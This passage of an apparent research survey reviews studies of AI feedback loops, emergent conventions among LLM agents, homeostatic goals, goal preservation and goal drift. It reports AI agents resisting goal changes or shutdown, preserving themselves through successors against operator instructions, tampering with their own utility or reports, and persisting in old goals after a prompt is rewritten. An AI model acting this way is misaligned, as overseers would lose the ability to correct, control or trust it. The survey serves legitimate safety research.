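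The double counting may also be partly avoidable. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trains models to change their beliefs when a conversation contains new evidence, but not when it contains old evidence arriving by another route. This reduced amplification in a simulated feedback loop. Nobody has shown that it works with a population of real users, who seldom say where their opinions came from.

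Qiu and colleagues tested their idea in two further ways. In a simulation, 100 agents running on a small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, held opinions on controversial topics taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. An authority running on the same model summarised their opinions and broadcast the summary, and the agents updated their views. On all four topics, opinion converged near one extreme of the scale. But the agents were instructed how much to trust the authority and received no outside evidence, so the result may reflect how GPT-4.1-Nano behaves more than how people do.

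The other test used WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations between 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT over roughly a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how diverse they were, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. The results were mixed:

- Among users of GPT-4, the diversity of these concepts fell over the year. Among users of GPT-3.5, it rose.
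- At all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in diversity turned downward.
- Among the most active 1% of users, diversity fell after version changes on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. The hypothesis requires each new version to have absorbed beliefs that earlier versions had reinforced. But new versions also differ in ability and style, and either difference could change what people ask about. Randomly assigning users to different versions would separate these explanations. In 2026, *The social consequences of AI delegation* still described the full loop, from homogenised human output back into training, as unstudied.

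Giving everyone a personal model might not prevent lock-in. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models writers who adapt to an AI assistant, identifies conditions under which personalised assistants preserve differences between writers. Qiu and colleagues had already argued that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Both can be right, because families with their own assistants could remain different from each other while each became more fixed in its own habits.

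### Conventions that nobody designed

AI agents also learn from one another, and groups of them can develop norms that no developer chose. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random, and each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. The agents remembered only their last five encounters and were not told that they belonged to a group.

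With all four models tested, the whole group came to use one letter, and groups of up to 200 agents did the same. The choice of letter was not random, even when single agents had no detectable preference. In a game with only Q and M, new agents running on Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A bias appeared once the agents had a history. Agents that had failed with M and then with Q went back to M in 85% of cases, while agents that had failed in the opposite order went back to Q in only 45%. Such asymmetries pushed group after group towards M. Testing each agent alone before release would not have revealed this bias. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of group size is also irregular and differs between models, so a test on a small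 group may not predict how a large one behaves.

Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority, agents that always used a rival letter. Once the minority was large enough, everyone else switched. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25% of the group. Among the agents, it ranged from 2% (about one agent in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group already used. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

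Barrie and Törnberg object in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may just be reproducing naming-game experiments from their training data. Ashery and colleagues answer in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that a model can recognise a game without following a memorised script, and that the direction of the collective bias varies between models.

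A larger test in August 2026 supports part of each position. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a similar game with 12 smaller open models, and conventions formed in ten of them. In five, however, every recorded pair matched from the first encounter, always on the first name in the list, so the agents had nothing to negotiate. When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the list in a different order, those groups took longer but still settled on the same name, so they seem to have shared a preference for the name itself. Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so list order cannot explain their result.

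Bin Tareaf found a measurable tipping point in seven models, none within the human range of 21% to 25%. Two groups switched at 20%, and five needed 30% or 40%. In two other models, a minority of 40% was not enough. Thresholds also depend on who meets whom, according to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), which uses simpler simulated agents. The evidence that agent groups have tipping points is therefore fairly good, but nobody can yet say how large a minority is safe in a new system.

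### Whether a group corrects itself

A group that has drifted away from its members' own judgement might return to it without intervention. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compares AI agents with people on this point. It adapts Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people chose among 48 unknown songs, sometimes after seeing how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents picked four titles from a list of 48, read the lyrics and decided which songs to recommend. Each group had 720 agents, who acted one after another and saw the running totals. Separate agents who saw no totals provided a measure of each song's own appeal.

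In the human experiment, early luck made some songs popular, but later listeners partly corrected this. In 15 of the 16 human groups, popularity moved closer to the songs' own appeal during the second half. Some AI groups moved closer and others moved further away, and their average change was near zero when the list put popular songs first. The AI groups also strayed further from independent judgement than the human groups did, on average about four times as far with the ordered list and nine times as far without it.

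More capable models were less influenced by the group. GPT-5 nearly matched the human level with the ordered list, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, strayed more than eight times as far. That is encouraging for newer systems, but being less susceptible did not ensure correction. The comparison with people is rough because the agents read lyrics instead of hearing music, and every AI group consisted of copies of one model. Different models in a mixed group might correct one another better.

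De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, offer an explanation of why some groups return and others stay where they are. They asked agents to choose between two opinions after seeing what everyone else in the group had chosen. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (everyone holds B) to 1 (everyone holds A). Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one formula fitted most of the results:

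probability of choosing A = ½ · (1 + tanh[k(m + h)])

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, k is the strength of conformity, and h is the model's own leaning towards A. Suppose k = 2 and h = 0.2. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. In a group where 95% hold B, it chooses A only 6% of the time, so about 94% of the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. A leaning of h = 0.3 would be strong enough to bring the group back to A.

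De Marzo and colleagues call the trapped state "misaligned", meaning only that the group holds the opposite of the opinion it would have chosen from an even start. Whether that is harmful depends on the opinions. Such a state could arise for more than 60% of the opinion pairs they tested on Gemma 3 27B, about 60% on a Gemini model and 30% on a ChatGPT model.

They also tried to change groups' opinions deliberately. They added 35 agents with a fixed opinion to a group of 50 and removed them once the group had switched. On a question about how to classify gender, the group kept its new opinion. On renewable energy, where the model's own leaning was strong, even 225 added agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily.

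These studies are all short compared with the life of a real agent society, and Hashemi and colleagues say that correction might still occur over longer sequences. The agents also saw a tally or earned points for agreeing, so the results may not carry over to looser settings such as Moltbook, where Li and colleagues found little mutual influence.

De Marzo and colleagues' agents had no memory of earlier rounds, and their models never changed, so restoring the original versions would have undone nothing. The change in the group lasted because each agent kept responding to the opinions the others displayed. To reverse it, an operator would have to reset the displayed opinions, hide them, or add enough agents with the opposing opinion.

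## Goals with an upper limit: homeostatic objectives

The refund agent in Shao and colleagues' experiments had one quantity to increase, its customers' ratings, and no rating counted as too high. Some researchers would instead give an agent several quantities to keep within range, so that too much counts as a failure just as too little does. The mathematics of such goals is well developed, but language models have had trouble keeping to them over long runs, and an agent's own updates can change a goal with an upper limit as easily as any other.

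### Reward as a reduction of need

Reinforcement learning trains an agent to collect reward, but it usually leaves open where the reward comes from. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derived it from the needs of an animal's body. They treat the animal's condition as a point H, with one coordinate for each regulated variable, such as glucose or temperature. Its drive, D, measures how far that point is from the set points:

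D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of variable i and hᵢ* is its set point. The numbers n and m shape the measure, and with n = m = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. If an outcome changes the animal's condition by K, the reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose the family wants 10 updates a week about where people are, and the grandfather needs 14 reminders to take his medicine. The household assistant has sent 7 updates and 10 reminders, so it is short by 3 updates and 4 reminders, and its drive is √(9 + 16) = 5. Three more updates would reduce the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. Another three would overshoot the target and raise the drive back to 5, for a reward of −1. The table compares the drive with a simple total, which an ordinary maximiser might use as its score.

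| Updates | Reminders | Total | Drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 24 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 17 | 5 |
| 13 | 10 | 23 | 5 |
| 24 | 0 | 24 | 19.8 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 33.1 |

The maximiser does best by sending 40 updates and no reminders. The homeostatic agent cannot get its drive below 14 without sending reminders, however many updates it sends. Neglecting one need also reduces the benefit of progress on the other. Sending the three missing updates lowers the drive by 3 points when the reminders are on target, by 1 when four reminders are missing and by 0.3 when all 14 are missing.

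Rewarding a fall in drive creates a loophole, because an agent could let a need grow and then collect the reward for satisfying it. If early and late rewards count equally, everything between the start and the end cancels out. An agent whose drive went from 5 to 100 and then to 0 would earn −95 + 100 = 5, the same as one that went straight to 0. Keramati and Gutkin prove that discounting closes the loophole. If each step's delay multiplies a reward by γ, a number below 1, the total is

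D₀ − (1 − γ) · (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the starting drive and D₁, D₂ and so on are the drives at later steps. The agent then earns most by keeping its deviations small throughout. With γ = 0.9, the detour earns −95 + 90 = −5, while the direct route still earns 5.

The upper limit can also fail if the agent receives another reward that has no limit. To model overeating, Keramati and Gutkin added a fixed bonus for tasty food, and their simulated animals settled above the set point. Suppose the assistant's drive is the squared distance from 10 updates, so that it loses 1, 3, 5 and then 7 points for successive extra updates. If it earns 6 points each time the parents thank it, it will send three extra updates. If the drive were the plain distance, it would lose only 1 point for each extra update and would never have a reason to stop.

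*Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026), a review of machines that regulate internal variables, combines the two kinds of reward by taking the task reward and subtracting a penalty for deviations in those variables. Candia-Rivera suggests that success at the task then cannot make up for severe internal instability. This is true only if the task reward has a ceiling or the penalty grows faster than the task reward.

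Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents also learned to avoid extreme states without visiting them. Of 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, none strayed further than 61 units in 1,500 trials. But each action moved an agent by only one unit, so it had many chances to turn back, which it would not have after an irreversible action.

### The case for several bounded goals

The AI safety researcher Roland Pihlakas argues for this design in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. His version penalises the deviations themselves, which avoids the loophole in rewarding their reduction:

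U = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²

U is the agent's score, xᵢ is the current value of quantity i, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its weight. Deviations are squared, so if all weights are 1, a deviation of 6 in one quantity lowers the score by 36 points, while deviations of 3 in each of two quantities lower it by 18. The agent therefore gains most by correcting whichever quantity is furthest from its target.

Pihlakas expects such an agent to be safer than a maximiser. If its task is to make 100 paperclips, it can stop at about 100, whereas a maximiser would keep looking for ways to make more. The homeostatic agent would also have a reason to avoid extreme effort on one goal, since that would usually push other quantities out of range. Once it has met its targets, it would have little to lose when people give it new ones, so it should be easier to correct or switch off. He also suggests including agreeableness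 and avoiding harm to the agent's operators among the targets.

Some goals, such as earning money, have no natural upper limit. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for these goals, so that each further gain counts for less. He also warns against balancing goals too strictly. An agent that switched between food and drink at every step would spend most of its time moving between them and get too little of both.

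Pihlakas reports that his workforce-planning software has used a similar method successfully for 15 years. This is good evidence that the formula can balance competing demands, but weaker evidence about safety, because a scheduling program has no opportunity to resist its users or rewrite its targets.

### Limits on repeated behaviour

*A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry, Pedersen and colleagues, 2025) sets an upper limit on how often an agent repeats an action. It draws on hormesis, a pattern in which a low dose helps and a high dose harms. The paper models each action as producing a short benefit followed by a longer, weaker harm. If the agent repeats the action before the harm has faded, the harms build up.

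Their example is an agent that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. With their parameters rounded, the net benefit of making f paperclips a minute is

B(f) = f² / (f² + 0.02²) − 3f² / (f² + 0.05²)

The benefit is highest at about 0.015 paperclips a minute, or roughly one an hour. It falls to zero at about 0.025 and is negative above that. The paper gives 9.2 for the parameter behind the figure of 0.05, but its formula produces the reported rates only with 12.4, the value it lists for a second scenario. In that scenario, the office needs a batch of five paperclips, and the limit is 12.

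Henry and colleagues chose the best rate in advance and adjusted the model until it produced that rate. The method turns a human judgement into a rule, but people still have to decide what the best rate is. They also warn that with some settings the benefit never turns negative. Changing the 3 in the formula to 1 would do this and so remove the limit.

For a new behaviour, the agent would look up similar behaviours in a database and use their settings, asking a person only if it found none. A self-evolving agent that added its own estimates to the database would be learning from its own output, with the risks of any closed loop. The method also addresses only repetition, so it would not stop an action that does harm the first time.

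### Whether language models keep to the limits

Pihlakas later tested whether language models could pursue bounded goals. In Pihlakas and Kuriakose's *BioBlue* (2025), Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini each did four simple tasks, with ten runs of 100 steps per task. At every step the model saw the current numbers and its latest reward, then chose how much to consume or harvest:

- Keep one internal variable near its target despite random changes.
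- Keep two independent variables near their targets.
- Divide a harvest between two goals with diminishing returns.
- Harvest potatoes without exhausting the crop.

Both models largely succeeded with one variable. With two, they often managed well at first and then drove one of the variables far beyond its target. In one of GPT-4o mini's runs, the target for each variable was 100, and the model's choices went as follows:

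| Step | Consumed for A | Consumed for B | A compared with target | B compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 0 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The model kept A close to its target throughout, so it had not simply lost the ability to do the task. In another run, it controlled both variables for about 40 steps. B then began to climb and ended 227 above its target.

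In the harvest task, Claude 3.5 Haiku began by dividing its ten units between the two goals. From step 11 it gave all ten to the first goal, which finished with a total of 1,076, compared with 154 for the second. A hint that balance was beneficial improved both models' results, but in one run GPT-4o mini still put everything into one goal from step 6 onward. With the potatoes, Claude took somewhat too much, while GPT-4o mini took too little and fell into repeating cycles of two, three and four.

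Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, add that some runs succeeded to the end, but a model usually did not recover once it had gone wrong. The failures came long before the model's context was full. They published the logs of individual runs but no failure rates, arguing that averaging would hide failures that began at different steps or affected different goals. They could still have counted the failed runs. Without a count, the experiment shows that such failures happen but not how common they are. Both models date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the test with current models.

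The models may fall back on maximising because their training rewarded it, or because their training combined different goals in a simple weighted sum. A later version of *BioBlue* favours another explanation, that the models continue the pattern of their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The run in the table fits this, since from step 31 the model chose 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 units for B. It is less clear why the problem appeared with two goals but not with one. The tasks do not require a record of past actions, so removing that record would be a simple way to test whether the models are continuing a pattern.

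A few lines of code could do better on the two-variable task by making up any shortfall and otherwise waiting. Developers could therefore leave such regulation to a program outside the model. In *The Pro-Action Operator*, Gerpe tests a related design, in which six linked thermostat-like components surround a language model and report their state in its prompt. The agents adjusted their cooperation to their opponent in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate. This is evidence that such a design is feasible, but it does not test whether the components can hold a variable within range for long.

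### Machines that look after themselves

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed instead that machines should regulate their own condition, as animals do. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) builds on this idea and calls such a machine vulnerable, because it becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens.

Candia-Rivera would go further and let an agent adjust its subgoals according to its internal state. The obvious objection to such machines is that they have a reason to protect themselves, including from people who want to switch them off. Yoshida and Man's work suggests addressing this by making people's condition part of the machine's own.

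They tested this with two simulated agents, only one of which could reach food. At each step, that agent either ate or passed food to its partner. An agent's energy was high or low, and high energy had a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. Low energy added about 3 points to an agent's drive. In some conditions the agent with the food also felt half of its partner's drive:

D = D_self + 0.5 · D_partner

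The agent rarely shared without this coupling, even when it could see that its partner's energy was low. With the coupling, it learned to share, and both agents lasted much longer. When it could also see its partner's energy, it passed food mainly when the partner needed it. The same pattern appeared in two larger environments where agents had to carry the food.

In a further test, the agent could not read its partner's energy directly and had to infer it from outward expressions. It learned how its own expressions related to its own energy and assumed that its partner worked the same way. In the environment where it carried food along a row of five positions, pairs with coupling survived for more than 2,100 steps on average, and pairs without it for about 350. The assumption was correct because Yoshida and Man gave both agents identical expressions. People express their needs differently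 from machines, so a machine cannot learn what a person's silence means from its own energy level.

The experiments did not include a shutdown, and the formula shows why the reply is incomplete. If being switched off counted as low energy, it would add about 3 points to the machine's drive, while a person's distress at the machine's refusal to shut down would add at most 1.5. The person's need would count for more than the machine's only if its weight were above 1 instead of 0.5. Even then, the machine would have to judge correctly that the person would be better off if it were switched off.

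### Bounded goals in a system that changes itself

An agent whose goal has an upper limit may still put unlimited effort into checking that it has reached it. Suppose an agent has made its target of 100 paperclips, but there is a 1% chance that it has miscounted by one. If the penalty is the square of the error, its expected penalty is 0.01. If each recount halves the chance of a mistake, the first reduces the expected penalty by 0.005, the second by 0.0025 and the third by 0.00125, and every later recount reduces it a little more. If each recount adds a penalty of 0.001, the agent stops after three, but if recounting adds no penalty, it has no reason to stop. Pihlakas sees the same danger in safety goals, since an agent might use enormous resources to verify that it had done no harm. He recommends diminishing returns on checking too. That works only if the designers have set a penalty for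 using every resource available to the agent, including other people's computers.

Changing the target raises a harder problem. Suppose the family lowers its preferred number of weekly updates from 10 to 4. If the assistant judges the future by its old target, it will lose 36 points every week by sending four updates, so it has a reason to resist the change. If it judges the future by whatever the target is at the time, it can avoid the penalty by sending four updates or by persuading the family to return to 10. Such an agent would also benefit from steering people towards targets that are easy to meet. Pihlakas wants agents neither to resist nor to cause changes of target, but he acknowledges that the details still need work. His point that a satisfied agent has little to lose helps only when resistance takes effort, and the assistant might resist simply by not mentioning a privacy setting.

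The formula also doesn't protect its own targets and weights from updates. In Yoshida and Man's first experiment, an agent with high energy and a hungry partner has a drive of about 1.55. Passing food reduces it to 0.08, for a reward of 1.47. If the agent could instead set the weight on its partner's drive to zero, its own drive would fall to 0.05, for a reward of 1.50, and the partner would stay hungry. An update rule that compared only the drive before and after would slightly favour setting the weight to zero, but an agent that predicted both outcomes and judged them by its present goal would pass the food.

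## Whether an agent would preserve its own goals

An agent that judged every change to itself by its present goals would have a reason to leave those goals alone. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would therefore tend to protect their goals. If so, a self-evolving system might keep its goals stable without an outside regulator. The argument has since become a theorem, but today's language-model agents mostly don't meet its conditions.

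Omohundro illustrates it in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a lecture, with an agent that loves books. A malicious agent suggests a modification that would make it want to burn them. The first agent foresees that its later self would burn books, judges this by its present love of books, and refuses. It would accept a faster search algorithm, because that would help it to find more books. The argument has three premises:

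- The agent foresees how a modification would change its later behaviour.
- It judges that behaviour by the goals it has now.
- Those goals are definite and stable enough to rank the alternatives.

Omohundro expected agents to meet the last condition by making their own preferences consistent. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, so it has a reason to remove the inconsistency. Dropping any one of the three preferences would remove it, but the argument does not determine which one the agent would drop, so clarifying a goal can also change it.

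He also allows for exceptions. For example, an agent might deter attacks by giving itself a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm it, and letting others know.

### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument mathematically. At each step, the agent chooses an action and the utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function gives every outcome a score, here between 0 and 1. The agent adds up its expected future scores, discounting later ones by a factor γ per step.

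Suppose the household assistant can either keep its goal of serving the family, by which each week would score 0.8, or adopt a utility function that scores every outcome 1. If it switched, it would have no reason to help anyone, and each week would score only 0.2 by its old goal. Its decision depends on how it predicts its later choices and which goal it uses to score them.

| Agent | Predicts later choices from | Scores them by | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Decision |
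|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Either goal | Its goal at the time | 0.8 | 1 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present goal | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its goal at the time | Its present goal | 0.8 | 0.2 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface that lets it set its own utility to 1 forever by typing a command. A hedonistic agent types the command, and afterwards it may care only about stopping anyone from changing its utility function back. An ignorant agent sees no difference between typing the command and not typing it, so it may ruin itself by accident. A realistic agent foresees that typing the command would make it stop trying to win at chess, so it doesn't type it.

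A theorem on self-modification shows that an agent whose initial choices are optimal under the realistic valuation will make only modifications that are harmless as judged by its original goal. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved this for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

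Agents do not use the realistic valuation by default. An update rule that compared an agent's drive before and after a change would use the hedonistic valuation, and so would favour ignoring a hungry partner. The theorem also covers only the utility function, not the information fed into it. A chess agent that used the realistic valuation might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened.

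### How small errors of choice can grow

The theorem assumes an agent that always makes the best choice. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) relaxes this assumption and examines four kinds of error: a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs, the wrong discount factor, and sometimes choosing a slightly suboptimal action.

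With any of the first three errors, the ability to self-modify does not make the loss grow over time. The agent still chooses perfectly by its own slightly mistaken standard, so it rejects modifications that look worse by that standard. Errors of choice are different. If an agent's choices at the start may cost up to ε of the total value it could achieve, then by step t its modified self may be losing as much as

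min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1−γ))

where 1/(1−γ) is the most that any agent could achieve. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. With γ = 0.9, the most it could achieve is 10. Losing all of that from step 67 onward counts today as a loss of 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, which is less than 0.01. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore accept a modification that makes it worthless from step 67. With γ = 0.99, the same collapse could come at step 918.

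By comparison, an error of 0.01 in each of the utility function's scores would reduce the agent's total utility by at most 0.2 when γ = 0.9, however long the agent ran. A belief error of 0.01 would reduce it by at most 1.65.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this much. They also assume that the agent can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects it. Still, a near-optimal agent's successors may not be near-optimal. If an outside check confirmed at every step that the current version was within 0.01 of the best available, the loss could never exceed 0.01.

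### Trusting a successor

A realistic agent has to foresee what its modified self would do, which is hard if that self is more intelligent. *Vingean reflection* compares this to the position of the programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer. They could not predict its moves, but they had good grounds for believing that it would play to win because they understood how it searched through possible games. The general rule, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call the Vingean principle, is that an agent must reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, because predicting them in detail would require it to be as intelligent as they are. Their paper is summarised in *New report* (2015) from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI.

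In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve building successors much like themselves, which would in turn do the same. The simplest design for such an agent runs into a problem called the Löbian obstacle. Let T be the set of axioms and rules an agent uses in its proofs.

1. The agent takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe.
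2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule.
3. It cannot check each of the successor's future actions, but it knows that every one of them will come with a proof in T.
4. To conclude that the actions will be safe, it needs a proof in T that whatever is provable in T is true.
5. Löb's theorem rules this out unless T is inconsistent.

According to the theorem, if T contains a proof of "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then φ is provable in T. The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then φ is true". Suppose that L is provable. T then also contains a proof that L is provable, and the two together give a proof of φ. By the starting assumption, φ is then true. So if L is provable, φ is true. This is what L states, so the argument is a proof of L, and φ follows.

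Now let φ be "2 + 2 = 5". If T contained a proof that all its theorems were true, it would also contain a proof that 2 + 2 = 5.

The agent can still trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that everything provable in T₀ is true, T₂ be T₁ plus the same axiom about T₁, and so on. A household assistant that started with T₁₀₀ could approve a successor that used T₉₉. If it replaced itself every night, it would reach T₀ after 100 nights and could not approve another successor in this way. Limiting the length of proofs does not automatically help, because a version of Löb's theorem also holds for bounded proofs.

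Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle but considered the underlying problem only partly solved. Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to act entirely on formal proofs, but they regarded agents that do as the best formal model available.

Agents that reason with probabilities avoid Löb's theorem. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that certain agents of this kind would not strictly prefer to modify themselves. These agents use updateless decision theory, which chooses the response the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. The proofs assume that only outward behaviour affects the agent's success. For an agent that makes one decision at a time, they also assume that its decisions do not work against each other.

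That last assumption can fail. Suppose an agent chooses a button twice, and the experimenter erases its memory of the first choice. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects to press red the other time, its best choice is red, but it would earn more by rewriting itself to press green both times. Demski and colleagues call their own assumption "bold and unjustifiable" because it comes close to assuming the trust they set out to explain.

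### Where a language model's goals are

A language-model agent has no single utility function to protect. Its parameters contain tendencies from training, its system prompt contains standing instructions, and its memory contains lessons from earlier tasks. These can conflict, and an update may change one without the others. The agent often doesn't choose its updates. The refund agent's memory grew after every task, but the agent never compared its future with and without the new entry. The goal-preservation argument doesn't apply to changes the agent never evaluates.

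In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models rewrite their own system prompts. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote improved versions, tested them in conversations and decided when to stop. Over 54 runs, both Claude models always chose to stop, while GPT-4o did so in 11% of its runs. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 rounds. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in the prompts of all six models and persisted through the revisions.

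However, Stroganov measured what the prompts contained, not how the models behaved. The parameters also stayed the same, so a model could have produced the same values again each time without protecting them.

In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) gave each coding agent, all running on Claude Opus 5, a short statement of values that favoured, for example, bold changes or caution. Each agent improved a program over 15 sessions, and the software restored its original statement before every session. Agents with the bold values scored higher on new data than agents with the cautious ones. When agents could revise their own values, the best-performing group got worse, the worst-performing group improved, and the gap narrowed. This suggests that the agents did not all keep the values they were given, though scores are only indirect evidence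 about values. The agents may have become more alike because they shared the same parameters.

Training can make a language model more inclined to preserve itself. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to identify with different things. In a hypothetical scenario about building a successor, the original models left it under the operator's control in 96% of responses and made it a continuation of themselves in 4%. Models trained to identify with their model family, goals or preferences made it their continuation in 43% to 48% of responses, against the operator's instructions. Pu and colleagues note that research on systems that reuse their own improvement methods has focused more on gains in ability than on whether constraints also survive.

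### Goal drift during long tasks

An agent can also lose its goal within a single task, while its parameters stay fixed. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured this in a simulated investment firm in *Technical Report*. The system prompt gave the agent a goal, such as minimising carbon emissions, and messages from clients and staff pressed it to pursue profit. The drift score measures how much less of its budget the agent invested in line with its goal than in an undisturbed run, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

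Four models given a plain statement of their goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Telling the models that the stated goal was their only one significantly reduced drift in every case.

Models had more trouble returning to a goal after pursuing another one. Arike and colleagues told them to seek profit temporarily and then go back to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly after 64 steps of seeking profit, but GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Models were worse at selling shares they already held than at choosing suitable new ones.

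Most models drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler of the same length, so the length of the text between the instruction and the decision did not explain the drift. Drift increased when they replaced the models' own earlier responses with random strings. This suggests that models imitate the pattern of their past actions, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

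Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. When the only pressure came from messages, all the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini did not. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a portfolio from a GPT-4o mini agent that had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. An agent that begins each day by reading a log of earlier work could inherit drift in the same way. The effect of an inherited record was quite different in a simulated emergency room, so results from one setting may not carry over to another.

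An agent may also drift from its prompt because of a goal in its parameters. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents break some instructions much more readily than others, and that one likely reason is how well each instruction fits the model's values. An agent that breaks an instruction because it fits those values poorly is still acting in line with its training.

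The right remedy depends on how the agent lost the goal. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift, where the goal is missing from the agent's later context, from binding drift, where the goal is present but the agent loses track of what it refers to. If the rule that health news is private is missing from the household assistant's context, a reminder may help. If the rule is still there but the assistant applies it to Maya's whereabouts instead of her grandfather's appointments, repeating it may not be enough.

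A program outside the model can keep track of a goal, but only if it can count the results. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to keep working until they had completed a set number of valid items. On one type of task, agents with a program that recorded progress had success rates of 69% to 78% and submitted no duplicates. On another, agents with a program that tracked the remaining work had success rates of 25% to 50% in settings where standard controllers never finished.

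### Goals that people need to change

Goal preservation is useful only if the goals are good. Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent with a badly specified utility function would resist its designers' attempts to correct it. It might also stop itself from learning. For example, if the assistant's utility function changes as it learns about the family, its current function gives it a reason to prevent further changes.

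If the assistant's fixed goal were to follow whatever the family currently agrees on, it would no longer have that reason. But as with movable targets, it could still gain by influencing the family. Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people change it or switch it off, as a form of trust in people. A corrigible assistant would not prefer to encourage, prevent or manipulate the family's decision. But their theorems are about an agent's trust in its own later decisions.

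Menon and colleagues tested whether models would accept a new goal by having them seek profit for 15 steps, then rewriting the system prompt to call for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, so they drifted from the new goal by persisting in the old one. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that evaluators still have no standard criterion for telling drift from acceptable adaptation.

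Menon and colleagues observe that drift currently makes it harder for an agent to pursue a deceptive plan over a long task, so an agent that never drifted could be more dangerous if its goal were harmful.

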